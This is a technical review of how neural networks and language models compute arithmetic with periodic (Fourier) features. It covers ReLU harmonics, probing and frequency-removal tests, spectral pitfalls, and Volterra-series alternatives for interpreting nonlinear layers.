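The phases, however, were spaced about as unevenly as if they had been placed at random. The gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. By a rough calculation, random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of about a quarter of the integral's average size. The actual error was 3% to 5%, so the phases and weights together are much better balanced than they would be by chance.

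The team also calculated a bound on the error without running the network. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding these worst cases to the small errors in the doubled phases gives a bound that holds for all 3,481 inputs. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, which is 11 to 16 times the actual errors.

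These bounds show that the explanation captures some of what the layer does, but they are too loose to prove that the network adds correctly. They also apply only to the |x|/2 half of ReLU, which produces the second harmonic. For ReLU as a whole, the best bounds were 81% to 95% for three of the four frequencies and about 130% for the fourth, which is worse than assuming the layer outputs nothing.

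The team trained 150 more networks from different random starting points to test how general the account is. In 100 of the 151 networks, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron not dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. Among the 100, the doubled phases had an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency in 78 networks. The integration error was below 10% for 82% of network-frequency pairs. The account therefore fits most of these networks well, but the team calculated the last two figures only for networks that passed the frequency test.

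One result did not fit the pizza algorithm at first. Its formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained 98%. The other half of ReLU, x/2, accounts for the difference. Most neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, with a phase of about 2φ_i + 180°. The x/2 half passes this wave on unchanged, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

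When the midpoint is close to the centre of the circle, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term supports the correct answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of |x|/2, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. The output wave at the doubled frequency therefore comes partly from a harmonic created by ReLU and partly from a wave already in the input, and the output spectrum alone cannot distinguish the two.

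### Replacing ReLU after training

If the network mainly needs the second harmonic from ReLU, other functions that produce one should work in its place. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this on a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on all sums modulo 23. They replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining the network. The middle column of the table gives the second harmonic that each function produces from a wave of amplitude 1.

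| Function | Second harmonic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.21 | 100% |
| Absolute value | 0.42 | 100% |
| x² | 0.50 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 0.50 | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.44 | 100% |
| e^x | 0.27 | 100% |
| x | 0 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 0 | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3%. He and colleagues conclude that the network depends on the even-order part of the activation function, the part that has the same value for x and −x. Their evidence is causal because they changed the computation and observed the effect on the answers.

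Squaring makes it possible to write out everything a neuron contributes. Up to a constant, the contribution to output c is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets is useful. The other two depend on the phase, so they cancel across neurons if the phases are well spread. He et al. compare this to a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy answer but the noise cancels.

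One error remains after the vote. The factor in front contains cos(w(a − b)), and multiplying it by the useful term produces waves that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, an effect called intermodulation between the two inputs. If the network uses every frequency equally, as this one nearly does, the formula gives these two false answers peaks about half as high as the correct answer's. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, the relative scores are 10.5 for 9, 4.75 for 8 and 10, and −1 for all other answers.

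### Square waves instead of cosines

The weights can follow square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value, instead of cosines. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the sums modulo 97. The networks had separate input weights for a and b, and in most neurons both sets were close to square waves. The output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, φ_a + φ_b. The doubled phase in the pizza networks is a special case of this rule, because those networks process both numbers with the same weights, so φ_a equals φ_b.

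ReLU can multiply square waves exactly. If s_a and s_b are each either 1 or −1, then

ReLU(s_a + s_b) = ½ · (1 + s_a + s_b + s_a · s_b).

Both sides equal 2 if both values are 1, and 0 otherwise. The product s_a · s_b contains a large cos(w(a + b) + φ_a + φ_b) term, so the neuron carries out the multiplication step of the clock algorithm. If φ_a and φ_b vary independently from neuron to neuron, the average score depends only on a + b − c, and the pizza algorithm's weakness disappears.

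Swaroop also built networks from ideal waves with random phases. With 128 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave an accuracy of 79.7% and cosines 74.8%. With squaring as the activation function, square waves gave 98.6% and cosines almost 100%. Swaroop suggests that training may therefore push ReLU networks towards square waves. But He and colleagues and Yip and colleagues also trained ReLU networks, and their weights were close to cosines, so the activation function can't be the whole explanation. The training settings also differed. For example, Yip and colleagues used 80% of the sums, compared with Swaroop's 30%, and a hundredth of the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training).

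A single square wave can produce peaks in the spectrum that look unrelated. It has 81% of its power at its main frequency and 9% at the third harmonic. On a list of 97 numbers, a square wave of frequency 20 has its third harmonic at 60. That is above the Nyquist frequency, so the harmonic appears at 97 − 60 = 37, and the spectrum has peaks at 20 and 37.

In Swaroop's experiments, networks trained on addition with 30% random labels answered only 0.4% of new sums correctly. Swaroop then extracted each neuron's main frequency and phases, and replaced its input weights with ideal square waves and its output weights with cosines. The rebuilt networks answered 95.8% of new sums correctly. The original networks had therefore learned suitable frequencies and phases, but something else in their weights, probably memorisation of the wrong labels, outweighed their effect on the answers. Clear Fourier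 features in a network's weights don't guarantee that its answers follow the corresponding algorithm.

Swaroop interprets this as a clue to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns to answer new ones much later. On this view, the algorithm is largely present during memorisation, and later training refines it.

### Why neurons settle on one frequency, and when they don't

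Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the waves to the training data. For a fixed a, the list of correct answers is the list of b values shifted by a places. The leading terms in the training equations therefore contain shift matrices, whose eigenvectors are the waves of the DFT, so each frequency evolves almost independently early in training.

Every neuron has three strengths at each frequency: one for its weights from a, one for its weights from b and one for its output weights. Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. A frequency that starts slightly stronger therefore grows ever faster, and neurons with no strong frequency shrink towards zero. He et al. describe the same competition as a lottery, in which the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases usually wins.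 The derivation by Wang et al. assumes small initial weights and a smooth activation function, so it does not directly cover ReLU.

A ReLU neuron can end up with no main frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, analysed a single neuron trained on every sum without weight decay. At the start, the neuron is active only for 0 + 0, and its output weights favour the wrong answers. Gradient descent reduces the neuron's input until ReLU switches it off. It then receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. Apart from a constant, the weights are a spike at zero, so their power is spread equally over all frequencies, with 3.4% at each for p = 59.

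Random initial weights lead to this outcome with nonzero probability, though it could be very small. An appendix, which Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, describes another neuron that stays active but memorises a single sum. Both examples need an activation function that is exactly zero over some range, so the question is still open for functions such as softplus.

The counterexample does not conflict with the algorithms above, because a single neuron can't solve modular addition. Trained networks can also contain neurons without a clear frequency, but when Swaroop silenced them, accuracy changed by only 0.0004 on average. The network needs enough neurons that share a frequency, with phases spread so that the unwanted terms cancel, and an activation function that creates waves that depend on the sum of the inputs. It can then add using either cosines or square waves, with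 ReLU or another suitable activation function.

### Periodic features in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text in which people write numbers in base 10. A wave of period 10 gives the last digit of a number, a wave of period 2 gives whether it is odd or even, and waves with long periods give its approximate size. For 36 + 47, the wave of period 10 shows that the answer ends in 3, and a wave of period 100 places it near 83.

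Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, summarise two earlier studies of Fourier features. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that the feed-forward layers, which contain the activation functions, mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use high frequencies to compute remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which can encode a number's remainder as a position around a circle and its size as a position along an axis. To add a and b, the model builds the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b.

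The broadest survey, a correlational one, is *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), which compared the number embeddings of models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all the models, but embeddings of other tokens showed no such agreement.

They also trained probes to read numbers from the activations at every layer of six models. Each probe scored the candidates 0 to 999 using only sine waves with learned frequencies, amplitudes and phases. They tested the probes on numbers missing from the training data, in sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. The probes were over 90% accurate in most cases, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Because the test numbers were new to the probes, this is good evidence that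 the activations vary periodically with the number, but it doesn't show that the models calculate with these waves. A spike in the spectrum is even weaker evidence, because some models have spikes but no remainders that a linear probe can read, as the next section explains.

Štefánik and colleagues also report that making a model's number representations more sinusoidal can reduce its arithmetic errors. Bolton and colleagues note that the procedure steered the activations towards known correct answers, so part of the improvement could come from giving the model the answer. That possibility weakens the result as causal evidence.

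Errors provide more indirect evidence. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A separate feature for parity would explain this, since the model could represent parity correctly and still get the exact digit wrong. But the rate was only 69.5% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and close to chance in the Llama and Gemma models. The team also did not examine activations.

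### Changing the features in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 by the method it uses for ordinary addition, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not rotate August by six steps, as in the clock algorithm, although earlier work had made this plausible by finding that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

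The main evidence comes from patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. The team identified a few directions in the activations that carry the answer to each task, then copied the activations along these directions between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching. Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt made it output 14. Over 60% of such transfers gave the expected number, if answers exactly 100 too large count as correct, and none gave a month.

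These transfers distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 at this stage. For 63% of the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, the transfer still produced the correct sum, so those errors came from converting the sum into a month.

To test the periodic features themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then set the phases of these waves to match a different sum while Llama processed questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers shifted towards the new sum. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

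Most of the calculation happens in the feed-forward part of layer 18, mainly in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. Two of them track parity, and removing only those two made Llama more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

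Unlike the neurons in the small ReLU networks, each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number to be added, so the multiplication gives Llama a direct way to combine the two numbers. The outputs of the neurons in each group then add up to a point on a circle, whose angle gives the remainder when the two numbers' sum is divided by that group's period.

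The circle of months appears to play no part in this step. Feucht and colleagues detected it in every layer at the word "August". At the end of the question, where Llama computes the sum, they could reliably detect a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had formed. They searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a weaker circle. They also studied only one model and did not work out how its later layers turn 14 into February.

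## Testing whether a spectral peak carries usable information

A peak at period 10 in the spectrum of a model's number embeddings does not guarantee that the model can tell numbers apart by their last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Convergent Evolution* and trained a language model that has the peak but cannot make the distinction. Their test is a linear probe trained to predict n modulo T from the embedding of the number n, which for T = 10 means predicting the last digit.

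### What the power at a period measures

Let x(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1, where N is a multiple of T. A pattern that repeats every T numbers can contain a wave of period T and its harmonics, so Fu and colleagues add up the power at all of these frequencies:

Φ_T = sum over j from 1 to T − 1 of ‖F(j)‖², where F(j) = (1/√N) · sum over n of x(n) · e^(−2πijn/T).

The factor 1/√N is a convention that makes the total power equal to the sum of the squared embeddings.

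Now sort the numbers into T groups by remainder. Let μ_r be the average embedding of group r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Raising n by T turns the exponential through j full turns, so all N/T numbers in a group share the same exponential factor. Therefore

F(j) = (√N/T) · sum over r of μ_r · e^(−2πijr/T).

Apart from the factor in front, this is the DFT of the list of group averages. By Parseval's theorem, its squared magnitudes add up to T times the sum of the squared averages. Leaving out j = 0 has the same effect as subtracting μ from every average first, so

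Φ_T = (N/T) · sum over r of ‖μ_r − μ‖².

The mean squared distance between the group averages and the overall average is the between-class scatter, written Tr(S_B). The equation therefore says that Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. (One remark in the paper inverts the factor, but the proof has it the right way round.)

The power at period T thus measures how far apart the groups are on average. A probe has to classify individual numbers, so its accuracy also depends on the within-class scatter, which is how far the members of a group lie from their own average.

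### Equal peaks, different accuracy

A small version of the construction in the paper's proof shows the difference. It uses the numbers 0 to 7 and T = 2, so the groups are the even and the odd numbers. Each number is written as n = 2m + r, where r is 0 or 1, and its embedding is the single value x(n) = r + Bm. A linear probe on a single value is a threshold.

| B | Embeddings of 0 to 7 | Power at period 2 | Power at other nonzero frequencies | Best threshold |
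|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 of 8 correct |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 of 8 correct |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 40 | 5 of 8 correct |

The averages of the two groups always differ by 1, so the power at period 2 is 2 for every B. Raising B spreads out the members of each group until the groups overlap.

In this example, the growing power at other frequencies is a warning sign, but with more than one unit, even the full power spectrum can fail to reveal the problem. In a model with two units, the embeddings (r + m, 0) and (r, m) have the same total power at every nonzero frequency, because r and m share no nonzero frequency. But a probe can read parity perfectly from the first unit of (r, m), while on (r + m, 0) it gets at most 5 of 8 right. The power spectrum sums power over all units, so it doesn't show whether the periodic signal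 and the other variation lie in the same direction.

The theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict n modulo T better than chance. It also shows that, however large Φ_T is, there are embeddings for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin. The proof of the second result uses a long list with a large B, where the remainders repeat the cycle 0, 1, ..., T − 1 along a line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most T intervals, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/T + (T − 1)/N. For the last digits of 1,000 numbers (T = 10, N = 1,000), this bound is 10.9%.

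A linear classifier can sometimes tell even numbers from odd better than chance without any power at period 2. Suppose the even numbers have the values −3, 1, 1, 1 and the odd numbers 3, −1, −1, −1. Both averages are zero, so there is no power at period 2, yet a threshold at zero classifies 6 of 8 correctly. Logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, the kind of probe in the paper, can't do this, because when the averages are equal its best fit gives the embedding zero weight. There is also no linear classifier that can separate even from odd numbers perfectly without power at period 2.

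### Language models with peaks but no readable remainders

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with a single token for each number from 0 to 999. They report probe accuracy as Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), which is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe.

For a transformer, kappa was 96% at T = 2 and 85% at T = 10, which corresponds to accuracies of 98% and 87%. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had more power than the transformer at T = 10, but its kappa was near zero for every T. The ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along the best direction was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The transformer had a slight advantage because it was trained with a different optimiser. With the LSTM's optimiser, the transformer's kappa at T = 10 was 72%, still far above the LSTM's. Adding residual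 connections to the LSTM raised its kappa to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10.

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, without any model, presumably because people write round numbers more often. To find out what else in the text matters, Fu and colleagues changed the transformer's training data. The peaks were nearly the same after each change.

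| Training text | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85% |
| At most eight numbers can influence each other | 77% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| No number can influence another | 45% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Number sequences exchanged between texts | 29% |
| Every number token redrawn at random | chance |

The last row shows the result of replacing each number token with an independently drawn random one, which preserves only how often each number occurs overall. The peaks remain, so the counts alone are enough to produce them. These models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the embeddings have to reflect how common each number is. This may be how the peaks in the counts reach the embeddings.

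The failure arises in the embeddings, before any activation function has acted on them, so harmonics and intermodulation do not explain it. A nonlinear layer can even help recover the information. At B = 2 in the example above, the embedding is the number itself. No single threshold on it reliably separates even from odd numbers, but a layer of ReLU units can do so by computing a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that later layers can't recover the information.

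### What this means for earlier studies

Fu and colleagues cite *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* as studies that inferred modular structure from spectra. The criticism is fair if one considers only the spectra. In *Progress measures*, the embeddings had six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five, so one of the peaks seems to do little.

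However, both studies also changed frequencies inside the network and measured the effect on its answers, and those results do not depend on whether a probe can read the embeddings. Fu and colleagues also found a kappa of at least 98% at T = 2, 5 and 10 for GPT-2 XL, the main model in the second study, so the peaks in that model do come with readable remainders. Their result is a more serious problem for studies that report only peaks.

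One experiment in the second study looks weaker in this light. GPT-2 small reached 54% test accuracy when trained on addition from random weights, and 100% in all five runs when given frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model. Those embeddings contain much more than their spectral peaks, so the peaks may not explain the improvement. A useful control would freeze embeddings from a model trained on redrawn number tokens, because those embeddings have the same peaks but no readable remainders.

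### A ladder of tests

The tests below support increasingly strong claims about a peak:

1. Compare the spectrum with baselines, to see whether the peak reflects more than the data or the method.
2. Train a probe, to see whether the information is readable.
3. Remove the frequencies, to see whether the answers depend on them.
4. Keep only those frequencies, to see whether they are enough.
5. Predict what the network will do in a situation that played no part in the analysis.

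For number embeddings, the baselines should include the raw counts of number tokens. Štefánik and colleagues also used random pieces of words as a baseline. These too had more power at a few frequencies than at others, but their power was spread much more evenly than it was for numbers.

A probe needs to be tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. Fu and colleagues' embeddings have 1,024 dimensions for 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of those numbers, even a random one. A probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Štefánik and colleagues tabulate cases where a probe recovers the correct result of a calculation but the model answers wrongly, and cases where the model answers correctly but the probe does not.

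### Removing frequencies

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* removed frequencies from a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. The filter replaces a layer's output with the nearest vector that contributes none of the chosen frequencies to the scores of the number tokens. Accuracy was 99.7% without the filter, and the table gives accuracy after filtering the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both.

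| Frequencies removed | Attention | Feed-forward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the accuracies, because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. Without low frequencies in the feed-forward layers, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Both patterns fit the idea that low frequencies give the approximate size of the answer and high frequencies give its last digit.

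The bottom row also shows why one should remove frequencies from both types of layer together, since removing them from one type alone can understate their importance. Removing high frequencies from only the feed-forward layers lowers performance by less than 2 percentage points, but doing so after the attention layers have lost theirs lowers it by another 51 points.

Separate frequencies can compensate for each other's removal in the same way. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examined a recurrent network that adds modulo 113 using six frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output matrix left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively, one at a time, gave accuracies of 100%, 100%, 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and finally 0.9%, which is chance. Removing only single frequencies would have suggested that none of the six was important.

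Accuracy hides such effects because it stays at 100% as long as the correct answer has the highest logit for every input. The loss is more sensitive because it also depends on how far that logit is above the others. In *Progress measures*, removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found several weaker frequencies in modular subtraction that did not count as key frequencies but whose removal still raised the loss.

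A test that removes directions from a network's activations also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, removed the eight directions along which a small transformer's activations varied most with the answer. In networks trained only on addition, this lowered accuracy by 99 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.1. In networks that also had to pick the larger of two numbers, removing eight random directions lowered accuracy by 23 points. Without the control, one could have mistaken this general fragility for evidence about particular directions.

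### How a nonlinear layer can rebuild a removed frequency

Deleting a wave before an activation function does not guarantee that it is missing afterwards. The function y = x + x² from an earlier section shows what can happen. For the input cos u + cos(2u + p), the output at frequency 2u is

cos(2u + p) + ½cos 2u.

The first term passes through unchanged, and the second is a harmonic of the wave at u. Deleting the input wave at 2u leaves the harmonic in place. At p = 0, the deletion reduces the output amplitude at 2u from 1.5 to 0.5. At p = 180°, the amplitude is 0.5 both before and after the deletion, but the wave changes sign. In this second case, an analyst who looked only at the output's power at 2u would conclude that the deletion had no effect there.

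This can mislead in two ways. If accuracy hardly changes, the network may still depend on the frequency, because a later layer has rebuilt it from other waves. If accuracy collapses, the deleted wave may have mattered only because it was used to produce a harmonic or an intermodulation product that the output layer reads. Both can plausibly happen in the modular-addition networks of the last section, where ReLU doubles the frequency of its input and a weaker wave at the doubled frequency is often already present.

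Other components can also compensate for the removed information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) tried to remove frequency information from layers of Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. The prediction error changed by less than 3%, regardless of which layers were chosen. The paper suggests that some of the information remained in a nonlinear form or in attention components that the removal did not reach.

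Later layers can rebuild a frequency after it is removed. To check for this, one can recompute the spectrum, including its phases, after every later layer. One can also remove the frequency at every layer, as the GPT-2 XL study did, or remove it after the last activation function, where nothing can rebuild it. The study of recurrent networks also supports this last option. It found that removing a frequency from earlier weight matrices weakened other components too, and that control over single frequencies was best at the output matrix.

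### Keeping only the chosen frequencies

The opposite test discards everything except the chosen frequencies. Riemenschneider and Frank ran both tests on one-layer transformers that did arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial "languages" with separate tokens for the same numbers. They recorded the feed-forward activations for every pair of inputs a and b, and took a two-dimensional DFT of each unit's grid of values. For addition, they selected the five strongest frequencies among the waves that depend only on a + b.

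They analysed 20 networks for each of five combinations of tasks, all with at least 98% accuracy before the test. When only the mean and the five selected waves were kept, average accuracy was between 94.1% and 100%. When only those waves were removed, it fell by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. These networks have only one feed-forward layer, so no later activation function could rebuild the missing waves. The lowest average, 94.1%, came from networks that also learned to pick the larger number. Accuracy varied considerably among these networks, so five frequencies are probably too few for some of them. It took 72 training runs to obtain 20 networks with at least 98% accuracy for this combination of tasks.

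A wave in a + b has the same value for every pair with the same sum. Keeping only these waves therefore replaces each activation with a smoothed average over all the pairs that share its correct answer, which in effect uses the correct sum to clean up the activations. This could explain part of why restricting the neurons to waves in a + b at the key frequencies cut the loss by 77% in *Progress measures*.

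The side effect matters little in networks that are already almost perfect, but a network that answers many pairs wrongly could do much better after the cleaning. In an extreme case, the networks that Swaroop rebuilt from ideal waves did far better than the originals. A test that keeps frequencies should therefore also check whether the filtered network makes the same mistakes as the original. If it doesn't, the frequencies are enough to solve the task but don't fully explain what the original network does.

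### Predicting new behaviour

An explanation that fits the data used to develop it may still fail elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks. They used waves fitted to ordinary addition to shift Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting the waves' phases to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. They chose which periods to change by examining activations from the new tasks, so the prediction was not entirely blind.

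The same account explains why Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 when the team copied activations from a question about months into an addition prompt. All the periods they had found divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase in every wave and cannot be distinguished from these waves alone. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

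A model's ordinary errors are a weaker test, because different methods can produce the same errors. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, every error that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made was a multiple of 10, as were 93% of those made by GPT-J, a smaller open model. This pattern would occur if high frequencies determined the last digit correctly and low frequencies gave the wrong approximate size. But a model that added digit by digit and dropped a carry would also be off by a multiple of 10.

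A spectral measure can change before a network improves and still be no use for predicting the improvement. *Progress measures* tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and this loss began to fall before the network could answer new sums. However, one can calculate it only after training has finished, when the key frequencies are known. The paper says that it cannot predict when the sudden improvement will come.

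Riemenschneider and Frank predicted from the arithmetic that two languages could be mismatched in a network that learns only addition, because all the sums remain correct if every input in one language moves up by d and every answer by 2d. Such a shift changes only the phases of the waves, so a power spectrum can't detect it. In networks that had learned only addition, the two languages used nearly the same eight directions for their answers, but reading one language's answers with the other's output tokens was only 1.1% accurate, against 0.9% by chance.

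Subtraction removes part of this freedom, because a − a must equal zero however one relabels the numbers. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore expected networks that learned both operations to agree on zero but not on other numbers. They trained classifiers in one language and tested them in the other. A classifier for "the sum is 0" was right 81% of the time, and one for "the sum is 1" was right 52%, where chance is 50%.

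## Alternatives that track interactions between frequencies

A power spectrum shows how strong each wave in a layer's output is, but not which input waves combined to produce it. Volterra series and Boolean Fourier expansions add terms for products of inputs. The bispectrum measures the phase relations that such products create. Scattering networks use a nonlinear step whose effect on frequencies is easier to follow than ReLU's.

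### Volterra series

A convolution gives each input sample its own weight. A Volterra series also gives a weight to every product of two samples, every product of three, and so on:

y(n) = h₀ + sum over m of h₁(m) · x(n − m) + sum over m₁ and m₂ of h₂(m₁, m₂) · x(n − m₁) · x(n − m₂) + ...

Here h₀ is a constant, h₁ is an ordinary convolution kernel, and h₂ is the quadratic kernel. Araujo-Simon (2023) notes in *Compositional nonlinear audio signal processing with Volterra series* that the series can represent any shift-invariant system in which the influence of past inputs fades to zero over time.

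The quadratic kernel has a two-dimensional Fourier transform, H₂, which assigns a gain to every pair of input frequencies. Each pair contributes to the output at the sum of its frequencies, so the quadratic part of the output is

Y₂(k) = (1/N) · sum over j of H₂(j, k − j) · X(j) · X(k − j).

The difference waves come from negative frequencies. If a system squares each sample separately, H₂ is 1 for every pair of frequencies. Adding a filter changes H₂, and the change depends on whether the filter comes before or after the squaring. The table uses the two-sample average from the first section as the filter, with input waves of amplitude 1 at 1/8 and 1/4 of a cycle per sample.

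| System | Amplitude at the sum, 3/8 | Amplitude at the difference, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 |
| Average, then square | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Square, then average | 0.38 | 0.92 |

A filter before the squaring weakens the two input waves, so it reduces the outputs at their sum and difference frequencies equally. If the filter comes after the squaring, it weakens the higher of those two output frequencies more. The quadratic kernel can therefore show whether a filter acts before or after the nonlinear step.

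The main obstacle is the number of coefficients. Each output unit that depends on all 768 units of a BERT layer has 768 linear coefficients, 768² = 589,824 quadratic ones and 768³, or about 453 million, cubic ones. The order of the factors in a product doesn't matter, so only 295,296 of the quadratic coefficients and about 76 million of the cubic ones are distinct.

### A polynomial for ReLU

A Volterra series consists of polynomials, but ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because its slope jumps there. One can instead fit a polynomial over the whole range of values that a unit receives. If these values follow a Gaussian distribution, Hermite polynomials are the natural terms to build it from. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) uses the version that begins with 1, x and x² − 1. The product of any two different terms averages to zero under a standard Gaussian, so each coefficient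 can be calculated separately. Stopping the expansion at a given degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states.

For ReLU and a standard Gaussian input, the average of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), the average of ReLU(x) · x is ½, and the average of ReLU(x) · (x² − 1) is again 1/√(2π). Dividing the last of these by 2, the mean square of x² − 1, gives

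ReLU(x) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1).

The mean squares of the three terms are 1/(2π), 1/4 and 1/(4π), which add up to 0.489. The mean square of ReLU(x) is 1/2, so the three terms account for 97.7% of it. Kim's formula for the average spectrum of a wide random layer comes from the same expansion.

The 98% figure makes the approximation look better than it often is. The constant and linear terms account for 82%, and they produce no interactions between frequencies. The figure also depends on the average input being zero. If a bias lowers the average to −1, so that the unit is active on only 16% of inputs, the best quadratic captures 81%. A particular signal also may not be Gaussian. For the wave cos u, the quadratic fitted to a Gaussian of the same variance gives a second harmonic of amplitude 0.141, while ReLU gives 0.212.

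### Volterra series as an analysis tool

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) applies such approximations to trained networks with one hidden layer. It derives formulas for the best-fitting polynomial when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. On MNIST, quadratics explained well over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The Hermite calculation makes this plausible, since a quadratic explains 96.7% of the variance of a single ReLU unit with standard Gaussian input.

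The paper also tested whether the polynomial describes the network itself by building adversarial examples from features of the linear and quadratic approximations. These examples worked on the original ReLU network. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the approximations predicted the network's response to new inputs.

A polynomial of degree n for d neurons and k inputs needs a table of d · kⁿ numbers, so the table grows exponentially with the degree. According to the paper, the method can do little to interpret a network that a quadratic fits badly. Depth makes a bad fit more likely, because composing two quadratic layers gives a polynomial of degree four.

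Li and Zhou (2021), in *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective*, show that a Volterra series can approximate most convolutional networks. They replace the whole network with "proxy kernels", one for each order. Their estimation methods cover orders zero and one, which are a constant and a linear filter. Interactions between frequencies begin at order two, so these two kernels can describe a network's overall linear response but not how it combines frequencies.

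### Networks built from Volterra layers

Most recent papers use the series to design networks rather than to analyse existing ones. In *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, Roheda and Krim (2020) built a network for recognising actions in video whose filters use products of nearby pixels and frames, instead of activation functions, for nonlinearity. A window of 3 × 3 pixels over three frames contains 27 values, so a filter needs 27 linear, 729 quadratic and 19,683 cubic weights. To avoid the higher-order kernels, they apply quadratic filters one after another. Their formula for the resulting order gives 16 for three filters, but the correct value is 8, because each filter doubles the degree.

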